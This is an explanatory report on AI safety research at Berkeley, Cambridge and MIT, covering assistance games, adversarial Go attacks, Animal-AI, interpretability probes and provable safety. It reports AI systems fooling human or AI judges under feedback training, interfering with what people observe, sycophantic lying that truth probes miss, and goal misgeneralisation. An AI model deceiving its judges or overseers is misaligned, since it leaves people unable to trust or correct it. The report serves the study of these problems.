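Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After building a house once for practice, each person built it four more times in random order: alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. It had learned to respond to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

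The study was small, and the participants had a fixed plan in front of them. Most people who ask for help have a much vaguer idea of what they want.

### Assistance games and feedback training

AI companies adopted a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a chatbot's responses and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

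Laidlaw and colleagues argue that rewarding a chatbot for responses that look good to human judges gives it the wrong incentives, because it can gain by fooling the judges. The method also usually judges one response at a time, so the chatbot has little reason to ask a question now to give a better answer later. An assistant in an assistance game is rewarded for achieving the person's real goal, so it has a reason to ask and no reason to deceive.

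The Minecraft experiment didn't test that argument directly, because it included no assistant trained with human feedback. It had only the imitator, which corresponds to an earlier stage of the companies' training. The researchers explained that single moves in Minecraft are hard to judge, and that imitation alone can make a chatbot nearly as good as full feedback training does. But their imitator learned to assist from nine recorded sessions, while the new assistant practised extensively with a simulated person. That difference may partly explain the large gap between them.

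Feedback training is also much easier to apply. A company needs only people's opinions of the responses, whereas an assistance game requires a model of the user, a list of possible goals and a way to check whether the assistant achieved the right one. In Minecraft, a computer can compare the house with the plan. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a written task and another judge whether the chatbot completed it. The chatbot would have less to gain from fooling the user, but it might learn to fool the judge. Their proposal for programming is stronger, because the assistant would have to pass tests that the user couldn't see.

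Assistance games also don't remove every incentive to mislead people. Garber and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others showing that an assistant may interfere with what a person can observe, even in an ideal game where both want the same outcome.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

CHAI has also studied how existing AI systems fail. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, looked for ways to beat Go programs that play better than any human. They trained an opponent, called an adversarial policy, to exploit a particular program's weaknesses rather than to play well in general.

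*CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) describes the method that beat the Go programs as "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". Russell took the result as evidence that such programs don't understand Go in the ordinary sense, and that good performance in normal games reveals little about what a neural network will do in unusual ones. He also saw it as an argument for his larger aim of building systems that people can prove to be beneficial.

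The result matters for assistance games too. The off-switch theorem describes an ideal machine that calculates probabilities correctly, but the Minecraft assistant uses a neural network to estimate what people want. If a network can play Go at a superhuman level and still lose to a silly strategy, another might estimate human goals well in nearly every situation and be confidently wrong in a strange one. Carey's robot was confidently wrong because of a sign error, but a trained network could develop the same fault without a programming mistake.

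### CHAI's agenda in 2026

CHAI's research has always extended beyond assistance games. In May 2023, Russell's list of its research areas also included resistance to attacks like the one on Go programs, cooperation among several people or machines, the social effects of AI, and recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. CHAI's student researchers had published 32 papers in the previous year.

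The best recent guide to the centre's interests is the call for posters for its June 2026 workshop. CHAI listed 15 topics, one of which covered assistance games along with other kinds of collaboration between people and AI. Others included the safety of large language models, interpretability, AI governance, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Several topics concerned systems designed so that engineers can understand or check them, such as program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to meet a specification, and the formal verification of AI systems.

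The topics in the call for posters include bounded rationality, the study of how people and machines decide with limited time and information. The early papers on assistance games left much of that problem unsolved. The call shows what the centre wants to discuss with visitors, which may differ from what its own staff are working on.

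## Cambridge's two centres and their broader agenda

A philosopher, an astronomer and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded CSER. They had no technical research programme like Russell's at Berkeley, and Tallinn mainly wanted influential people to take the dangers of AI seriously. CSER went on to study pandemics, volcanoes and nuclear war as well as AI. CFI, which grew out of CSER, studies only AI, but its research ranges from animal psychology to science fiction.

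### A centre to lend the subject a reputation

Tallinn came to the subject through Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. The two met in California in March 2009, and after four hours Tallinn was convinced that Yudkowsky's argument deserved attention, even though his institute belonged to neither industry nor academia. But almost nobody with influence was listening. Tallinn concluded that many people judge an argument by the reputation of whoever makes it, and that this one therefore needed more reputable supporters.

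In the Copenhagen taxi, Tallinn told Huw Price that he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer, Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013). Price invited him to Cambridge and introduced him to Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College. Tallinn says the founders chose CSER's name strategically. Together with Cambridge's credibility and a distinguished advisory board, the name made the subject hard to dismiss on reputation alone. He jokes that CSER's main contribution has been an answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" He had hoped that rivalry with Oxford would spur researchers on, but the two groups got on too well.

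Before becoming CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh ran research programmes at FHI on emerging technologies and on modelling catastrophes, according to OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He took the Cambridge job somewhat reluctantly, at Bostrom's encouragement, and the two kept working together. By late 2015 they were leading the Strategic AI Research Centre, an Oxford-Cambridge collaboration funded by FLI, CSER reported.

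### How CSER helped to create CFI

CFI began with a competition in which the Leverhulme Trust asked universities for ideas for new research centres and chose four. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop Cambridge's proposal, and *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, describes CSER and the university's humanities research centre, CRASSH, as pivotal to it. The trust's ten-year grant paid for a centre in Cambridge with partners at the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and Berkeley.

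When the University of Cambridge (2015) announced the award, almost a year before CFI opened, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that CFI would build on CSER's work on high-level AI and place it in a broader context. He mentioned different kinds of intelligence, responsible development and autonomous weapons.

Price became its director. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani appointed Deputy Director of the new Leverhulme Centre* (2016). Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, joined as executive director that July. Of the three, only Ghahramani worked on machine learning.

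### CSER's research

By 2020 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had four areas of research: biological catastrophes, extreme environmental risks, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Supervolcanoes and badly aligned AI have little in common physically, but governments struggle to prepare for either because they have little or no experience of such disasters and waiting to learn from the first one would be too dangerous.

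CSER published 24 works in 2022, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023). Two of the most widely covered were about worst-case climate change and the need to prepare for huge volcanic eruptions. Its researchers also advised the United Nations, the World Health Organization and several governments on pandemics, nuclear risk and AI.

CSER's work on AI has mostly concerned policy, including Shahar Avin's contribution to FHI's report on malicious uses of AI. CSER and CFI now share a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility, which Ó hÉigeartaigh directs. Its researchers study how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, look for ways to influence those effects, and work with governments and companies to put their proposals into practice. This work is more like that of FHI's governance group than like mathematical research on off switches.

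### CFI's programmes

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists the joint programme as one of its five. Trust and Society examines how AI currently affects fairness, accountability and democracy. Innovation and Praxis develops tools and methods for making AI and for using it in creative work. Narratives and Justice has worked with the Royal Society on how fictional and factual stories about intelligent machines influence research and regulation, according to the centre's *AI: Narratives and Justice*.

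Kinds of Intelligence compares machines with people and other animals. In an interview with Harry Armstrong (2017), *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*, Cave explained why a centre for AI should be interested in crows and octopuses. Even a pocket calculator does arithmetic far better than a person, and in a completely different way, yet people tend to imagine an intelligent machine as a sort of human. A machine might be brilliant at one kind of reasoning and hopeless at another. If so, "human-level AI" is a poor guide to when a machine becomes dangerous, because the machine could pass the human level in some abilities years before others.

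Cave also saw a political reason. Western philosophers have often argued that the most intelligent should rule, so calling a machine intelligent may affect how much power people give it. Stories about AI may have the same effect.

Cave, CFI's executive director, had different worries from Bostrom's. He thought a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food, which could deprive people of AI's benefits, was as big a risk as the technology itself. He also worried that people would lose their skills and sense of purpose as machines took over their work. He held these views less than six months after CFI opened, so the centre's interest in AI's wider social effects dates from early on.

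### Testing AI like an animal

CFI's researchers worked with computer scientists at Imperial College and others to build Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory in which AI programs attempt problems that psychologists set for animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that they built it because programs had become superhuman at particular games but generalised badly to new problems, whereas animals often cope with unfamiliar situations.

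Animal psychologists also have long experience of telling an ability from a trick. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to his questioners' body language. A program can similarly rely on irrelevant features of its training examples. The usual precaution is to test it on problems that differ from those examples but need the same ability.

In Animal-AI, the player controls a ball in a square arena 40 times as wide as the ball. Touching a yellow or green sphere earns points, and a green one also ends the round. Touching a red sphere or a red patch of floor ends the round in failure. The score falls steadily, so wandering loses points. Walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks make the rewards harder to reach. There are 300 tasks in ten levels, with three versions of each. In one task, modelled on a maze with six arms, the player must collect all six pieces of food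 before time runs out.

More than 60 entrants competed in the Animal-AI Olympics in 2019. The organisers gave them the arena and every type of object in it but kept the tasks secret. Most of the programs used reinforcement learning.

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, compared 30 AI programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10. They turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into online games for the children. Children of all ages did significantly better than the programs on most of the tests, and also beat the competition's two top-scoring programs. The gap depended on the ability:

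| Type of task | What the player has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic navigation | Reach a reward and avoid hazards | Similar |
| Detours | Take an indirect route around an obstacle | Children better |
| Spatial elimination | Work out where a hidden reward must be by ruling out other places | Children better |
| Object permanence | Remember that a reward still exists when it is out of sight | Children better |
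| Tool use | Use one object to obtain another | Both poor |

The poor results on tool use show why the researchers needed to test people too. Adults easily overestimate what comes naturally to humans. In earlier laboratory studies, for example, children did not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they were about 8 to 10. Without the children's scores, the programs' failure at tool use might have looked like a weakness unique to machines.

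The comparison with animals is weaker than the project's name suggests. Psychologists have tested animals on physical versions of many of the tasks, but Voudouris and colleagues did not test any animals on the computer game. They hoped that later studies might do so with touchscreens, joysticks or virtual reality. The children had also spent years handling real objects before they saw the arena, an advantage that the scores don't measure.

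*Articulated Animal AI* (2024), which introduced a similar environment for a program with limbs, describes the competition's results as disappointing. A newer paper, also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, describes a major update to the original that allows a much wider range of experiments.

In 2024 CFI researchers gave the children's 40 tasks to the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without training them for the game (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024, *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*). Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short list of commands to move, turn or write down its reasoning. After the ball had carried out the commands, the model received a new picture and gave new commands. Each model tried each task three times.

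The children did better than the models. Some of the difference may come from the controls, since the models received no visual input while their commands were running and could not correct a bad turn midway. Companies have replaced all three models with much more capable ones, so the result is a baseline for later tests rather than a guide to what AI can do now.

Animal-AI measures ability rather than alignment, but the two are connected because engineers must know what a system can do to judge how much harm it could cause and which situations will confuse it. The Go programs that lost to a silly strategy in the Berkeley experiments had passed every ordinary test of skill.

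### A director without Bostrom's authority

In 2024, in the online discussion of FHI's closure, Ó hÉigeartaigh described how CSER made its decisions. He wrote that he had been too junior, "nowhere near being a professor", for Cambridge to give him the role Bostrom had at Oxford. CSER already had a board of senior professors, most of whom worked in other fields and held views quite different from his. The founder whose outlook was closest to his own had taken a hands-off role, for what Ó hÉigeartaigh considered good reasons.

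In 2015 he began to see how far this might limit his influence on the centre's direction and talked to Bostrom about resigning. Bostrom persuaded him that he would do more good by staying. At CFI he had his own programme, but it was one of several.

This is only his account, and other board members may remember it differently. If it is right, the arrangement helps to explain why the centres covered so much, because a board drawn from many disciplines is unlikely to concentrate on a technical problem that few of its members study. But senior professors can also speak up for a new centre within a university, and FHI badly needed that kind of help in its last years.

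### The charge that the centres lost their purpose

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, took a much harsher view in the same discussion. He wrote that organisations in FHI's position easily give in to outside pressure and become "a hollow shell of political correctness and vapid ideas". He thought that FHI had kept its independence and that even its closure was better than the path CSER and CFI had followed.

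Habryka gave no examples there, but he had explained some of his objections in 2019, when he helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund recommended $75,080 for Jess Whittlestone to spend a year at CFI studying how short-term AI policy might have long-term consequences. Habryka wrote that he was not excited about CFI's work and might not have made the grant if he had been deciding alone. He thought that reputation and politics drove much of the public conversation about AI ethics. Yet he praised one of Whittlestone's papers for identifying real conflicts between popular principles, such as the conflict between using more personal data to improve a service and protecting privacy.

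Ó hÉigeartaigh, posting as Sean_o_h, replied that he did not think the centres had been bad for the world, although they were quite different from what he would have built himself. He said his job had been to carry out a shared vision in which he was one influence among many. To pursue his own vision, he would have done better to become a professor first and then start something smaller. He doubted a full debate would be worth the effort, because each side might have to write something book-length and professional obligations limited what he could say.

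The charge of lost purpose is weak against CFI, which announced its broad agenda at the start. It is stronger against CSER if Tallinn's aims count as the original purpose. In a 2015 speech to AI researchers, he urged organisations working on existential risk to write code and build formal models, so that nobody would mistake their ideas for "post-modernist babbling". CSER mostly did not do this. But Tallinn was one of three founders, and another, Rees, had been writing about a wide range of catastrophes since 2003.

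The reply is also incomplete, because people can faithfully carry out a poor plan they all share. Habryka's deeper complaint was about the quality of the centres' ideas. Settling it would require comparing their papers with FHI's, which neither man did in the discussion.

Ó hÉigeartaigh guessed that perhaps a quarter of CFI's work was relevant to governing the most powerful future AI systems. He was commenting on a count that gave CFI the equivalent of 25 full-time staff, so a quarter would be about six people, in his own programme and in Kinds of Intelligence, which he described as doing mainly technical evaluation.

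### Alignment in the engineering department

Cambridge's main technical alignment group was in the Department of Engineering, outside both centres. David Krueger joined the department as an assistant professor in 2021 and built the group, which researched deep learning and AI safety.

Some of its best-known work used CoinRun, a video game in which a program runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When Krueger and his colleagues put it somewhere else, the program often ran skilfully past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go to the end, which had always earned the same reward as going to the coin. They called this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The experiment tested whether a program's goal carries over to new situations, whereas Animal-AI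 tests whether its abilities carry over to new problems.

As an engineering professor, Krueger could supervise doctoral students in machine learning without persuading a humanities school that the subject belonged there. But his group was built around one assistant professor, which made it vulnerable to his departure. He left in 2024 for the University of Montreal and Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he had done his doctorate.

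### The centres in 2026

Both centres now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which is part of the School of Arts and Humanities. The institute's third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, does most of the technical work. Its director, Anna Korhonen, said in the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* (2023) that the new institute would bring people who develop AI together with those who study its consequences. Her centre's projects include AI that helps people with disabilities type with their eyes, and some work on safety.

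The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* lists 53 staff. Cave is co-director of the institute and academic director of CFI. CFI's executive director is Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance. The Global Centre promotes fair and inclusive uses of AI, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*, which fits CFI's emphasis on justice. CFI's most pressing problem is replacing the Leverhulme grant.

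CSER's leadership has been less settled. In 2023 FLI gave it $1m, and described its support as paying for a director for five years. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took the post that July, but Columbia offered him a senior job in AI before he had served two years. CSER then advertised for a replacement on a one-year contract. According to the advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, the case for a permanent post depended on the success of a new master's degree. CSER also asked the new director to raise money and help "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

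Sonja Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. She works on nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's page *Sonja Amadae*. In May 2026 Cambridge helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons, and Amadae warned that a new arms race might be under way.

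Cambridge lets CSER recruit, but the centre has little secure money, which is nearly the opposite of FHI's problem in its last years. In early 2026 the institute advertised for an assistant professor to join CSER and teach on the master's degree. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* lists initial funding of three years.

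## Max Tegmark's MIT group and the study of what neural networks learn

Max Tegmark arrived at MIT in 2004 as a cosmologist. He is still a professor of physics, but his research group now works mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. The group tries to find out what existing networks have learned, whereas Russell's group at Berkeley designed machines that would learn what people want.

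### How a cosmologist came to study AI

Tegmark worked mainly on cosmology and quantum information for about 25 years, according to MIT's profile of him. He still contributes to HERA, a radio telescope project, but he now mainly studies the "physics of intelligence", the use of methods from physics to understand brains and AI.

The change was gradual. ML Anthology's list of his machine-learning papers, *Tegmark, Max*, starts in 2017, the year he published *Life 3.0*. It has six entries for 2017 to 2021 and 31 for 2022 to 2025, though it counts a few papers twice. The early papers are mostly about what networks can compute and how physics can improve them. Papers on how trained networks work inside first appear in 2022 and soon dominate. At Oxford and Berkeley the research came before the book, but most of this group's interpretability work came at least five years after *Life 3.0*.

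The Tegmark AI Safety Group's website lists one professor, four doctoral students and a master's student, though the list is undated. The group is far smaller than CHAI. Tegmark's students have come from computer science as well as physics, and he often works with people elsewhere. A group like this doesn't need a director or board, but it depends on one professor's interests.

Tegmark's MIT group does no campaigning. He campaigns through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of three non-profits he has helped to found, so MIT doesn't have to run or defend the campaigns. The group and FLI are separate organisations, but Tegmark is prominent in both.

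### Recovering formulas from data

Physicists often have a table of measurements and want the formula behind it. A computer can search for one, a task known as symbolic regression, but there are too many possible formulas to try them all. In *AI Feynman* (2019), Udrescu and Tegmark narrowed the search by using simplifying properties that formulas in physics tend to have.

Given a table of the positions of two objects, x₁ and x₂, and the force between them, the program first trains a neural network to estimate the force at positions that aren't in the table. It uses these estimates to check for properties that simplify the problem. If moving both objects by the same amount leaves the force unchanged, only the distance x₂ − x₁ matters, and the program can replace two variables with one. If the formula is a product of separate parts, the program can look for each part on its own. It then starts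 again on the simpler problem.

The program found all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, a textbook. Earlier public software had found 71. On a harder set of equations, the program's success rate was 90 per cent, compared with a previous best of 15 per cent.

In this method, a neural network learns the pattern, and the program then replaces the network with a formula that a person can read. Tegmark's plan for making powerful AI provably safe takes the same approach. He wants a proof because even a superintelligence "can't do the impossible", as he puts it in his Future of Life Institute profile. But equations in a physics textbook are short, and nobody knows whether a chatbot's knowledge has a description much shorter than the network itself.

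### Two ways to do the same sum

Even on a simple task, networks can learn methods that their makers didn't expect. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do clock arithmetic with 59 hours instead of 12. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found a network that solves such sums by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

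Some of their networks used a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at an angle of 15°. The midpoints of other pairs that add up to 1 o'clock, such as 11 and 2 or 5 and 8, lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the pair of opposite "slices" that contains the midpoint.

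The method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles, with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, compared with 91 per cent with three.

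The two algorithms also produce different patterns in a network's scores. In the Pizza algorithm, the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart, so the network should give the right answer a lower score. A formula for the Pizza algorithm accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in one network's scores, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent.

The algorithm a network learned depended partly on its attention mechanism, which controls how much each input affects the processing of the others. Networks tended to learn the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, with an abrupt switch between the two. Both kinds of network could answer every test question correctly, so their answers alone wouldn't have shown which algorithm they used.

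Most networks were less tidy than either. By the researchers' strict measure, only 34 per cent of the successful one-layer networks had clean circles, as did at most 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study. If most networks are hard to explain neatly on a task this simple, a language model will probably be much harder.

### Linear probes and a map of the world

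Researchers can't follow every calculation in a large language model, so they often look for one piece of information at a time. As a model processes a word, it produces thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something they already know as accurately as possible.

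Suppose a model had only two activations for each city (the numbers here are invented):

| City | First activation | Second activation | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quito | 1 | −2 | 0° |
| Cairo | 2 | −1 | 30° |
| Oslo | 2 | 2 | 60° |

The weights 20 and 10 fit all three cities. For Oslo, 20 × 2 + 10 × 2 = 60. To test the probe, the researchers use a city they left out. If the activations for Rome are 1.5 and 1.2, the probe predicts 20 × 1.5 + 10 × 1.2 = 42, which is about right. If a probe does this well on many new cities, the activations must contain information about latitude.

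Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for almost 40,000 places around the world, using Meta's Llama 2 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the probe for the largest model scored 0.91 on these places and 0.84 on the years historical figures died. It scored only 0.36 on places within New York City, many of them obscure. More complicated probes did hardly any better, which suggests that the model stores locations in a simple form.

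### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to probing is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. It can also produce information that the model doesn't have. For example, if a model recorded only which country each city is in, a probe trained on the correct latitudes could learn a latitude for each country and still produce a good map.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when they trained the probe. For each city, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true location than it put the city itself. For the largest model this error rose from 7 to 16 per cent, still far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The probe usually put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence that the model has a map of its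 own.

A causal test changes something inside the model and checks whether its output changes too. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity closely followed place or date. They set one "time neuron" in a smaller model to various values while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. When they switched off a "space neuron", the model got worse at predicting the word "Europe" in sentences about volcanoes and old cities. These tests show that the model uses some of the information, but not that it uses anything like a map.

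Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) made the maps less surprising in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, which reports similar patterns in much simpler programs that learn only how often words appear near each other. If two months appear together more often the closer they are in the year, it follows mathematically that the months form a circle in the program's representations. Similar statistics for places let a probe recover their coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark had presented their maps as evidence against the view that language models learn only superficial statistics. The later work weakens that argument, because fairly simple statistics can produce a map.

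### A direction for truth

A probe that could detect whether a model represents a statement as true might help catch a chatbot lying. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a probe using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Earlier probes had often failed on sentences containing "not", perhaps because they had learned which words go together, such as "Paris" and "France", rather than which statements are true.

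Marks, then at Northeastern University, and Tegmark trained some probes on statements together with their opposites. In the two larger models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish translations. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did badly on several datasets, so the truth probes were detecting something besides likelihood.

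The researchers also compared ways of finding the direction that separates true statements from false ones. The simplest is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. To test whether this direction had a causal effect, they added it to the model's activations as it processed a false translation, then asked the model whether the statement was true. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for the same confidence as with a true statement.

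In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, found a direction that scored only 0.33 on the same test, although the two directions classified the translations about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction the probe found.

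The causal test isn't conclusive either. A direction found from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the same model, though it was an unreliable test of truth. Likely translations are nearly always true, which may explain the score, but Marks and Tegmark left the question open. They also acknowledged that they couldn't separate truth from common belief using such simple statements.

Later researchers have found both support and clear limits:

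- *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how well a program could do from the wording alone. On the Spanish translations it would get 49 per cent, against 97 per cent for the probes, so that result holds up. But probes trained on "larger than" got only 7 per cent right on "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 55 per cent in the largest.
- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that in a model's early layers, probes trained on plain statements get negated ones almost exactly backwards. The problem goes away in the middle layers.
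- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for several kinds of truth work on one another but miss sycophantic lying, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Training a probe on every kind of example fixes this, but only for the kinds that researchers have thought to include.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues give a possible reason why a truth direction exists. They point out that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that tracks whether a text has been accurate so far can better predict the rest of it. They reproduced the effect in a very small model.

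### Features that aren't single directions

Latitude and truth each fit on a line, but the days of the week need a circle, which takes two dimensions. On a line from Monday to Sunday, those two neighbouring days would be as far apart as possible.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature needs more than one dimension. They count a feature as reducible if they can rotate and shift it to split it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts, and breeds of dog could be parts that are never active together, since a word usually names only one breed. A circle representing the days of the week doesn't split in either way.

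To find such features, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. They grouped parts that pointed in similar directions and found that two language models represented the days of the week and the months of the year in circles.

They then asked models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of 144 about months. When the researchers moved the model's activations to another day's place on the circle, its answer shifted towards the answer for that day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the activations in the layer. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles were the basic unit of the calculation.

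That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also has the circles. When asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers showed this by copying activations from one question to another. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, and activations from the question about August often made it answer "14" to an ordinary sum. Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding, for weekdays and hours as well as months.

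Both sets of experiments can be right. The causal test by Engels and colleagues shows that the model uses the circle, but not how it uses it. Moving the activations round the circle changes which month the model starts from, so it would change the answer whether the model then rotated the circle or added ordinary numbers.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, questioned another of the paper's claims, that the circle represents time continuously, with late Monday closer to Tuesday. They found that the time of day shifted a weekday's position on the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant words such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Pushing the activations round the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, but pushing them in another direction changed it by one or two hours. The model seems to represent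 the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to form a ring.

### Networks designed to be readable

The group has also tried to build networks that are easier to understand from the start. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a signal by a number, and each unit adds up its inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection applies its own adjustable function to the signal, and the units only add. The name comes from two mathematicians who proved that addition and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables.

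A KAN can learn to multiply using additions and squares, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. Someone who plots its curves will then see parabolas and may recognise the formula.

Ziming Liu, Tegmark and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) in 2024 and presented them at a leading machine-learning conference the next year. They reported better accuracy than larger ordinary networks on some small problems in mathematics and physics, but said KANs were usually about ten times slower to train. In *KAN or MLP* (2024), Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared KANs with ordinary networks of equal size or using equal amounts of computation. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, language and sound. KANs did better only at representing formulas, and an ordinary network could match them there if it used the same type of curve.

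KANs are therefore most useful in science, where the answer may well be a short formula. Small networks are also easier to read, since a person can look through 20 curves but not the billions that a KAN as large as a chatbot would have.

### The agenda in 2026

The group's website describes three aims: to find out whether an AI system is trustworthy, to make it more trustworthy, and to guarantee that it is. Most of the group's published work pursues the first aim. The papers from 2025 are mainly about ordinary language models, and some raise doubts about the field's tools. In *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Kantamneni (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find the weekday circles, didn't consistently improve probes. Kantamneni also studies how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, an approach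 that doesn't require anyone to interpret the stronger system's network.

Many researchers now share Tegmark's interest in what networks learn. Other groups, including researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, carried out the 2026 studies of months and weekdays, using more demanding tests than the original papers. His hope of replacing opaque networks with readable ones has gained much less support. The most capable AI systems are still opaque neural networks, and KANs haven't displaced the standard designs. Researchers can now explain how one model adds six months to August, but building a readable replacement would require explaining everything else the model does. Engels and colleagues see their work as a step towards turning networks into programs that a computer can formally verify.

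## Provable safety at MIT and Berkeley

Max Tegmark at MIT and Stuart Russell at Berkeley both want proof that a powerful AI system is safe, because even thorough testing can miss a dangerous failure. The main tool is formal verification, which uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. In 2026 AI models became able to write such proofs for short programs at about a dollar each, but nobody has written a specification for "do no harm".

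### What a proof guarantees

Take a function that reverses the digits of a whole number, on a computer that can store numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. Its specification might be that for every number the computer can store, the function returns the digits in reverse order, or 0 if the result is too large to store. The function moves one digit at a time:

| Step | Digits still to reverse | Result so far |
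|---|---|---|
| Start | 123 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | None | 321 |

The proof relies on the fact that, throughout the process, appending the remaining digits in reverse to the result so far gives the right answer. This is true at the start, and each step keeps it true, so the result is right when no digits remain. The argument covers every number, including those nobody has tried.

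A computer could test this function on all of its about four billion possible inputs. But a function that takes two such numbers has 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them at a billion a second would take almost 600 years.

The guarantee is only as good as the specification. If the specification required only that the output have the same digits as the input, a function that returned 123 unchanged would meet it, and the proof would be valid.

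### Constraining a cleverer machine

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only reliable way to control a machine more intelligent than its makers. Testers find only the failures they think to look for, and a more intelligent machine may find others. But no machine, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

Proofs can be extremely hard to find but are easy to check. One proof checker is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as they kept control of the checker.

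Tegmark and Omohundro would build this rule into hardware. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof that they met their specification, and drones and DNA-making machines would have similar controls. The programs would generally not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks are exceptionally good at learning, but once a network has discovered a good method, ordinary software might carry it out just as efficiently.

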